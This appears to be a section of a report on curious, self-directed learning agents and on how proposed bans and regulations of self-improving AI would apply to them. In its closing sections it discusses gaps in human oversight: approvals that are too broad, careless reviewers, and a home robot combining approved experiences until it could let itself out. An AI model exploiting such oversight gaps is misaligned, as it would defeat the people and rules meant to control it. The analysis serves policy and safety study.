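There is good evidence that an agent's influence over its own data matters in ordinary reinforcement learning. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein linked the movements of two young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that could steer developed adequate vision.

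Ostrovski and colleagues paired two Atari agents. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers compare the pair to riders on a tandem, where "only the front rider gets to decide on direction". The agents' networks had the same design but started with different random weights.

The passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that was good enough for its partner. Across 57 games, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and then learned from data the original kept producing. Its play still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games.

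The likely reason is that a network can overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in its data. An active agent eventually tries the action, does worse than predicted and corrects the estimate. A passive agent can't test its estimates this way. The passive agent did better relative to its active partner when the partner acted more randomly, because the data then covered more of the actions the passive agent might overestimate.

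The researchers' standard agents had no curiosity bonus, yet their choices still affected their learning, so the objection is right that this effect doesn't require curiosity. Curiosity changes the reason for those choices. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes a curious agent as one that "acts to learn rather than learning while acting". Dupoux and colleagues similarly distinguish between acting to improve a model of the world and improving that model as a by-product of pursuing a task.

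Once a coin-seeking agent has a reliable route to the coin, it has little reason to explore further, whereas a curious agent is rewarded for moving beyond what it already knows. An operator who knows the task can predict much of what the coin-seeking agent will practise, but much less about where a curious agent will go. The difference between the two kinds of agent is clearest when the curious agent is rewarded for learning progress, and less clear when it uses RND.

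In active learning, an agent can choose its own training examples while a person still checks each one. Suppose a program has 10,000 unlabelled photographs and can choose 500 for a person to label. If it estimates that three of the photographs have a 98%, 52% and 5% chance of showing a cat, it chooses the second, because that estimate is the least certain. Dupoux and colleagues note that choosing examples this way can greatly reduce the number a program needs.

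Like a curious agent, the active learning program picks its examples in order to learn. But it picks them from a collection that people supplied, and a person must look at each photograph it picks and label it before the program can train on it. An RND agent doesn't need a person to respond to its selections, and it may train on more than a billion game images that nobody has looked at.

### Measuring influence in both directions

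Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, offer a possible way to put numbers on this argument. They pair empowerment with its converse, plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. For one agent in one environment, with each action Aᵢ coming just before the observation Oᵢ, the two measures are:

empowerment = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

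plasticity = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the second line measures how much information past observations give about the next action, beyond what past actions already give. The sums run over all steps, but a more general version covers any interval of steps.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and watches a lamp that is either on or off. Over a long run, the averages per step are:

| Situation | Plasticity | Empowerment |
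|---|---|---|
| The lamp is random, and the agent presses the button that matches it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The lamp is random, and the agent always presses the left button | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The agent presses buttons at random, and they control the lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's influence on Bob (her empowerment) equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice (his plasticity).

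They also prove a limit on the two measures over the same period:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ T × the smaller of log₂(number of actions) and log₂(number of observations)

T is the number of steps. In the lamp example, the limit is 1 bit per step. The proof shows that the information shared by the actions and the observations is the sum of two flows, one in each direction. This sum can't exceed what either sequence can carry, so if one flow uses the whole capacity, the other must be zero.

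Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. In each room further right, the lever is more likely to work, until in the last room it controls the light completely. A mouse that stays on the right has the most control but can't learn how the light would behave by itself. Because the limit applies to a single period, the mouse could learn on the left first and then use its control on the right.

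### Could plasticity show who steers?

Plasticity and empowerment have several problems as measures of who directs the learning, although high plasticity seems to mean that the world steers the agent, and high empowerment that the agent steers what it observes.

In a deterministic environment such as the marsh, plasticity is always zero. The agent's past moves determine everything it has observed, so its observations add no information about its next move beyond those moves. The agent could learn the whole path and still have no plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's policy or memory instead, but leave this for later work.

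In the two RND runs, if the game flips a coin to send the agent left or right, and the agent's later actions reveal which room it entered, the coin adds 1 bit of plasticity. If the agent makes the same random choice itself, that choice adds no plasticity. Both trained agents could have identical skills. The measure depends on where the randomness came from, which has little to do with who directed the learning.

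Plasticity also doesn't distinguish learning from reacting. A thermostat that responds to an unpredictable temperature has plasticity but never learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore proposes reporting plasticity alongside a measure of learning, such as how much the agent's weights changed.

An agent that maximised plasticity wouldn't be a good learner either. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how to find such an agent in very small worlds. In one test, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where every action led to a random square, or to one where its actions worked reliably, and it went to the random room. In a test with two states and two actions, it ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity, close to the maximum of 1, and no empowerment. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, because the agent sought out randomness that it could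 react to but not control.

The largest gap is that the formulas include only the agent and its environment, not the designers who chose the reward and the update rule. One could treat the operator as the environment and measure how much the operator's interventions change the agent's later behaviour. Suppose the operator sets the curiosity bonus to zero or leaves it on, each with probability one half. If the agent's later behaviour always reveals which setting the operator chose, the operator has 1 bit of influence. If the agent explores exactly the same way under both settings, the operator has no influence, even though the setting still turns the bonus on and off.

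## How proposed bans on self-improving AI apply to curious agents

People who want to restrict self-improving AI have proposed tests based on whether somebody approved the improvement, how much of the work an AI did, or how much computing power the training used. These tests are simpler than measuring how many bits of influence an operator has over an agent, which would be hard to write into a law. None of the proposed wordings mentions intrinsic reward, curiosity or exploration, so whether a rule covers a curious agent depends on general terms like "improve", "approval" and "in the loop".

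The answer can differ between these five cases:

- An RND agent learns to play *Montezuma's Revenge* in a simulator.
- A home robot keeps learning after somebody buys it, and a reward for learning progress leads it to practise on whatever it finds in the house.
- Developers train a language model with a curiosity bonus, as Dai and colleagues did, and then release it with fixed weights.
- A language model writes the programming problems that it trains on, as in *Absolute Zero*.
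- A frozen language model investigates its surroundings and keeps what it learns as text, as in *WorldLLM*.

### Rules that depend on human approval

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things no AI should do. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes any AI that can create a new AI system of similar or greater ability without that approval and assistance.

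The rule concerns what a system can do, so a system could break it without ever improving itself. A home robot with its learning switched off might still break the rule if it could switch the learning back on.

The rule also requires human approval and assistance. An operator who starts an RND agent on Friday and returns on Monday has approved the run, but it isn't clear that anyone assisted with what the agent learned on Sunday. However, people wrote the algorithm that made every change to the agent's weights, which could count as assistance.

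The word "itself" is also ambiguous. A separate training program adjusts an RND agent's policy network, so the agent improves itself only if that program counts as part of the system.

Another of the statement's red lines forbids an AI from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent rewarded for its own empowerment would have a direct reason to cross that line. The scientists also wanted developers to be responsible for proving that their systems won't cross any of the lines. This would be hard for a curious agent's developer, who can't list in advance what the agent will seek out.

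In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't name any. The campaign's website gives examples, including a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say that they don't endorse any particular red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

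The organisers present this example as a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but unlike the Beijing wording, it doesn't require human assistance and covers only significant improvements. An RND agent that goes from zero to 8,152 points has improved enormously, but only at one game, so someone would have to decide whether that is significant. Elsewhere on the site, the organisers summarise the Beijing statement as a restriction on systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight is easier to provide than approval, because a person who watches an agent's score and can stop the run is overseeing it, even without approving anything it learned.

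### Rules against AI improving AI

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, considers the work an AI does rather than who approved it. One of its conditions, "No AIs improving AIs", would bar any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". An AI could still write trivial functions or correct a programmer's typos, but a language model couldn't train itself by optimising its own parameters.

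The condition applies only to "found systems", which are systems found by mathematical optimisation, the way training finds a neural network's weights. It doesn't apply to code that people write.

A curious agent usually contains both programs written by people and programs found by optimisation. With a bonus of 1/√N, people write the program that counts visits and calculates the reward, and optimisation finds only the policy that gathers the experience. In RND, optimisation also finds the predictor, whose errors determine the reward. In Dai's method, the language model's probabilities help determine how much it learns from each answer. In *Absolute Zero*, the model also writes the training problems. The found system contributes more to the training in each successive example, but a developer can't tell from the word "major" how much a ban would allow.

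A critic of the plan argued that any boundary between major and minor contributions would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. A researcher could argue that a program that searches for good training settings is a trivial function. Many programmers let an AI draft functions they could have written themselves more slowly, then edit the drafts. It isn't clear how much time the AI has to save before its contribution becomes major. AI companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the weakest interpretation.

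One of the plan's authors replied that the definition of found systems excludes most ordinary software. The objection to this was that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, are found systems.

The critic's point is convincing for coding assistants, whose contributions range from correcting a comma to writing a whole program. For curious agents, the difficulty is instead whether gathering experience counts as research and development. An RND agent gathers nearly all of its own training data but does none of the engineering, so whether it has a major role depends on the answer.

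### A restriction on closed loops

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an internet forum post, borrows a distinction from control engineering. A toaster on a timer is an open-loop system because it heats for two minutes whatever happens to the bread. An oven with a thermostat is a closed-loop system because it measures the result of its heating and adjusts. The post proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour "without going through a training process with a human in the loop". If a system needs somebody's help to improve, that person has a chance to judge whether the improvement is a good idea.

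Of these proposals, this one comes closest to banning machine-directed learning. It clearly covers the home robot. The RND agent is harder to classify, because people start and stop its training but nobody looks at most of the images it learns from. The proposal doesn't specify how much the human in the loop has to do.

The author admits that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when somebody connects them, and that a closed-loop system can look like an open-loop one until it is too late to control it. A language model with fixed weights, such as the frozen model that explores, may also look like an open loop while it changes its behaviour through its memory or the text in its context.

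One commenter suggested a narrower definition that counts a loop as closed only if the system receives an evaluation of how well its output served some objective. This would exempt a chatbot that only rereads its own earlier words, but not an agent with an intrinsic reward, because the reward is such an evaluation. WorldLLM also compares its predictions with what happens, so a frozen explorer of that kind would probably remain covered.

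Another commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems are closed loops too. A general restriction on closed loops would therefore affect much useful equipment. Engineers keep factory systems safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction the program can adjust them. Regulators could exempt systems with suitable limits, but limits are easier to set for the temperature of a chemical tank than for a robot exploring a kitchen.

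The author still favours a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop and guesses that it would make people "perhaps" 20% safer. The post includes no calculation for this figure.

### Limits on computing power

Other proposals ignore the question of who directs the learning. The draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits how much computing power anyone can use for training. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. *Article IV* sets these limits:

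| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand, and an international agency can refuse, monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Most experiments with curious agents use far less computation than these limits. Burda's RND agents trained on 1.97 billion frames. If each frame took a billion FLOP, probably an overestimate for such small networks, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the amount that requires a report.

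For a language model, a common rule of thumb is that writing a token takes about 2 calculations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. For a model with 4 billion parameters, like the one Dai and colleagues used, that makes 32 billion calculations per token. Curiosity training would reach the post-training ban only after about 3 trillion tokens:

10²³ / (8 × 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹²

By contrast, a developer who trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would break the treaty even if people had read and approved every sentence in the training data.

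It could be unclear whether to count home robots' computation separately or together. Suppose that each of 1,000 robots uses 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to learn in its owner's house, which is well below the reporting limit. Together they use 5 × 10²² FLOP. If they combine what they learn in a single model and the agency treats all this learning as one run, their maker would have to report it.

Before a run in the middle range, the developer must submit all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. This works well for a collection of text, but most of a curious agent's data won't exist until the agent starts acting. The agency can read the reward formula and inspect the environment in advance. After that, it would have to rely on monitoring and on saved copies of the model, which it can request during the run. It can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or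 behaviour.

The treaty would also let the developer go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend this deadline. The agency would also approve a set of small changes that the developer may make to the training procedure during the run. If a program like Agent57's bandit changes the weight of the curiosity bonus halfway through, it's not clear that this counts as a change to the procedure, because the bandit's rule was already in the code that the agency read.

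*Article VIII* restricts research into methods for creating frontier models, the most capable general systems, if those methods would make models more capable or AI more efficient. The agency would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. A person who invented a better curiosity bonus for frontier models could therefore be doing restricted research even without training an agent. The restriction would apply to the designers of a maze-exploring agent but not to the agent's exploration, because exploring a maze is not research into training methods.

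### Limits on capability

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban some systems for what they can do. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define artificial superintelligence in two ways. One kind of system "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of people across a broad range of tasks. The other is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. (In his Associated Press report, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first kind as exceeding human ability, but matching it is enough in the sponsors' summary.)

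Whether a system is illegal would depend on how capable it is, regardless of whether it taught itself everything or people trained it on textbooks. An RND agent that can play one video game is far from meeting either definition.

The phrase "easily be modified" could matter more for a curious agent than for other systems. Someone has to train a finished language model further before it gains many new abilities, but a curious agent may gain them just by running for another month. Few modifications are easier than leaving a program running. To apply the definition to a curious agent, a regulator would have to predict what the agent would learn.

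The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could lose the right to operate, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti reported that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill, introduced in September 2026, was still in committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when a new Congress meets in January.

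### American bills that require testing or disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938, includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. A system has to meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and pursue broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.
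- It may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

An autotelic robot could arguably meet the first condition modestly, and a curious agent might meet part of the third. But a self-modifying system is covered only if it also performs at a human level in most areas and its changes threaten human control. The word "independently" raises the same problem as "approval", because an RND agent chooses its experience without help but uses a learning algorithm that people wrote.

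The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a government testing programme before releasing them. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would use the test results to advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, which the bill itself doesn't ban.

The same bill defines artificial intelligence as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An agent that invents its own goals probably still fits this definition, because people define the reward for reaching those goals. But a developer could argue otherwise, and the definition would be better if it left no room for that argument.

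Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that this may give the bill enough support for the committee to consider it. Bill-tracking sites differ on its progress. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the referral as the latest action, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, which is not the committee named in the bill's official text. Neither site reports that the bill has passed.

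The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) bears more directly on who directs the learning. The government's standards institute, NIST, signs agreements with AI companies to test frontier models before release. Under the bill, each agreement would have to let NIST request information about how much the company used AI to develop the model. This could include an estimate of how much of that use took place "without human review" and an explanation of how the company made the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself.

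If a company trains a frontier model partly on problems that an AI wrote, and people read 2% of them, the company might have to report that 98% had no human review. This figure would roughly measure machine-directed learning, and none of the other proposals requires anything similar. A curiosity bonus would be less likely to appear in the reported figures, because a company could reasonably treat it as part of its training code and not as an AI system doing research.

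The bill doesn't restrict self-improvement, and its disclosure rules apply only to companies that sign a testing agreement. Representative George Whitesides, its sponsor, introduced it with Representative Pat Harrigan in August 2026 and has described its aim as finding out "who is actually training and improving these models" (Office of Rep. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists it as H.R. 10180, with a status of introduced and no recorded votes.

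Representative Brad Sherman worries that an AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes a bill that would fund research into monitoring and preventing several traits, including self-awareness, ambition and "establishing its own goals and objectives". Autotelic agents are designed to set their own goals, but one that decides to practise putting a cube on a shelf shows no sign of the self-awareness or ambition that Sherman describes. Monitoring would need to distinguish practice goals within a task that people set from goals that conflict with what people want. The bill would fund research on ways to do this and wouldn't ban the agents.

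### Systems that keep learning after sale

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after they are sold. These rules would cover the home robot only if it counted as high-risk, which depends on its uses and on whether its AI has a safety function. We will assume that the robot is high-risk.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the robot's maker will have to assess it before sale, and a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

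This works well for a robot that learns a map of each new home. The maker can describe the map, how the robot updates it and the expected range of errors. It works less well for a robot with a curiosity reward. Groth's simulated arm learned to balance cubes on their corners after about 70,000 episodes, although nobody had planned for it. If a home robot taught itself to open drawers, the maker could hardly claim to have determined this change in advance. The robot would then need a new assessment if opening drawers affected its compliance, for example because it could now reach the knives.

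The maker could document limits instead of skills, such as a maximum force and a list of objects the robot must not touch. Control engineers restrict adaptive equipment in factories this way. People could disagree about whether describing the limits would be enough to "determine" everything the robot might learn within them.

The Act also requires makers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. A curious robot's actions always influence its later inputs, so a robot that starts in the kitchen may learn a great deal about kitchens and handle everything else badly. The maker would have to control such effects without removing the feedback the robot learns from.

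These rules would not apply to the RND agent in its simulator as long as it remained a research project, because the Act generally exempts research and development done before a product goes on the market.

### The five cases compared

The table applies the five kinds of rule to the five cases. The entries on computing power and capability assume systems about the size of the ones researchers have tested.

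| Case | Human approval | AI improving AI | Closed loop | Computing power | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND agent in a simulator | Depends on what people must approve | Doubtful, since it only gathers data | Depends on what the human in the loop must do | Not covered | Not covered |
| Home robot that keeps learning | Covered, unless approval before sale is enough | Doubtful, since it only gathers data | Covered | Not covered, unless many robots count as one run | Not covered |
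| Language model with a curiosity bonus | Depends on what people must approve | Possibly covered, since the model helps set its own reward | Depends on what the human in the loop must do | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model that writes its own training tasks | Depends on what people must approve | Probably covered | Depends on what the human in the loop must do | Not covered | Not covered |
| Frozen model that explores | Depends on whether better notes count as improving itself | Doubtful, since it trains nothing | Covered | Not covered, since there is no training to count | Not covered |

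The closed-loop proposal gives the oddest results. It covers the frozen model, whose weights never change, but may not cover the model that writes its own training tasks, because a company's engineers run the training. Someone worried about an AI becoming much more capable through its own efforts would probably care more about the model that writes its own tasks. The rule against AI improving AI probably covers that model and not the frozen one.

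Removing the curiosity reward would change few of these answers, since an agent that trains only on the game's score also gathers its own data. The main exception is the language model, whose own probabilities would no longer affect its reward. These rules would therefore restrict curious agents mostly because of traits they share with other reinforcement learners.

Researchers also haven't agreed on which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The Institute for Security and Technology started its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* for this reason. The project aims to develop risk thresholds for systems that can modify their own behaviour.

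### What would a person have to approve?

Most entries in the first column of the table depend on what approval means. An operator could approve the setup, which includes the reward formula, the environment, and limits on the agent's running time and computing power. Or the operator could approve each experience before the agent trains on it.

Approving the setup takes little work. For an RND agent, somebody reads the code once, checks that the simulator has no connection to the outside world, and allows 2 billion frames of training. People use "approve" in a similar way elsewhere, since an official who approves a building approves the plans and not every brick.

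The loophole is that an operator can approve as broad a setup as they like. An operator could approve a reward for information gain, the whole internet as the environment, and a time limit of one year. The agent would then have explicit human approval for almost anything it learned. Even a narrow setup doesn't fully determine what an agent learns. In the two runs of the RND agent that began at a fork, the operator approved the same code and the same game, but one agent learned about ropes and the other about skulls.

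The Beijing wording may require more than human approval of the setup. Anyone who trains an AI already assists it by supplying code and computers, so if approving the setup were enough, the words "and assistance" would add almost nothing. The scientists may have wanted people to stay involved as the system improves, but their statement doesn't explain how.

Approving each experience would keep people involved, but it would take a lot of their time. If a reviewer looked at one frame per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, a single RND run of 1.97 billion frames would take about 274 years to review. The 100,000 episodes from Groth's robot arm, at 20 seconds each, would take about 70 working days. Active learning already meets this standard, because a person labels every photograph before the program trains on it.

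This interpretation would also restrict far more than curious agents. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself produces millions of positions that nobody has approved. If each one needed approval, most reinforcement learning would become impractical, including uses that hardly anyone considers dangerous.

Requiring a person to approve the agent's experiences would also leave loopholes. A reviewer with a thousand images to check may approve them without looking carefully. A company could have another AI screen the experiences, but then a machine would again decide what the agent learns from. Experiences that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. Suppose a home robot sees where its owner keeps the keys, practises turning a lock, and notices when the house is empty. The owner might reasonably approve each experience but still not want the robot to be able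 to let itself out.

An operator could instead approve the setup and then test the agent at intervals, much as the treaty's agency could inspect saved copies of a model. If the agent had to stop for a test every 10 million frames, an RND run would need 197 tests, which would be a lot of work but possible. A tester might notice that one agent knew nothing about the room on the right, but testers find only the abilities they think to test for.
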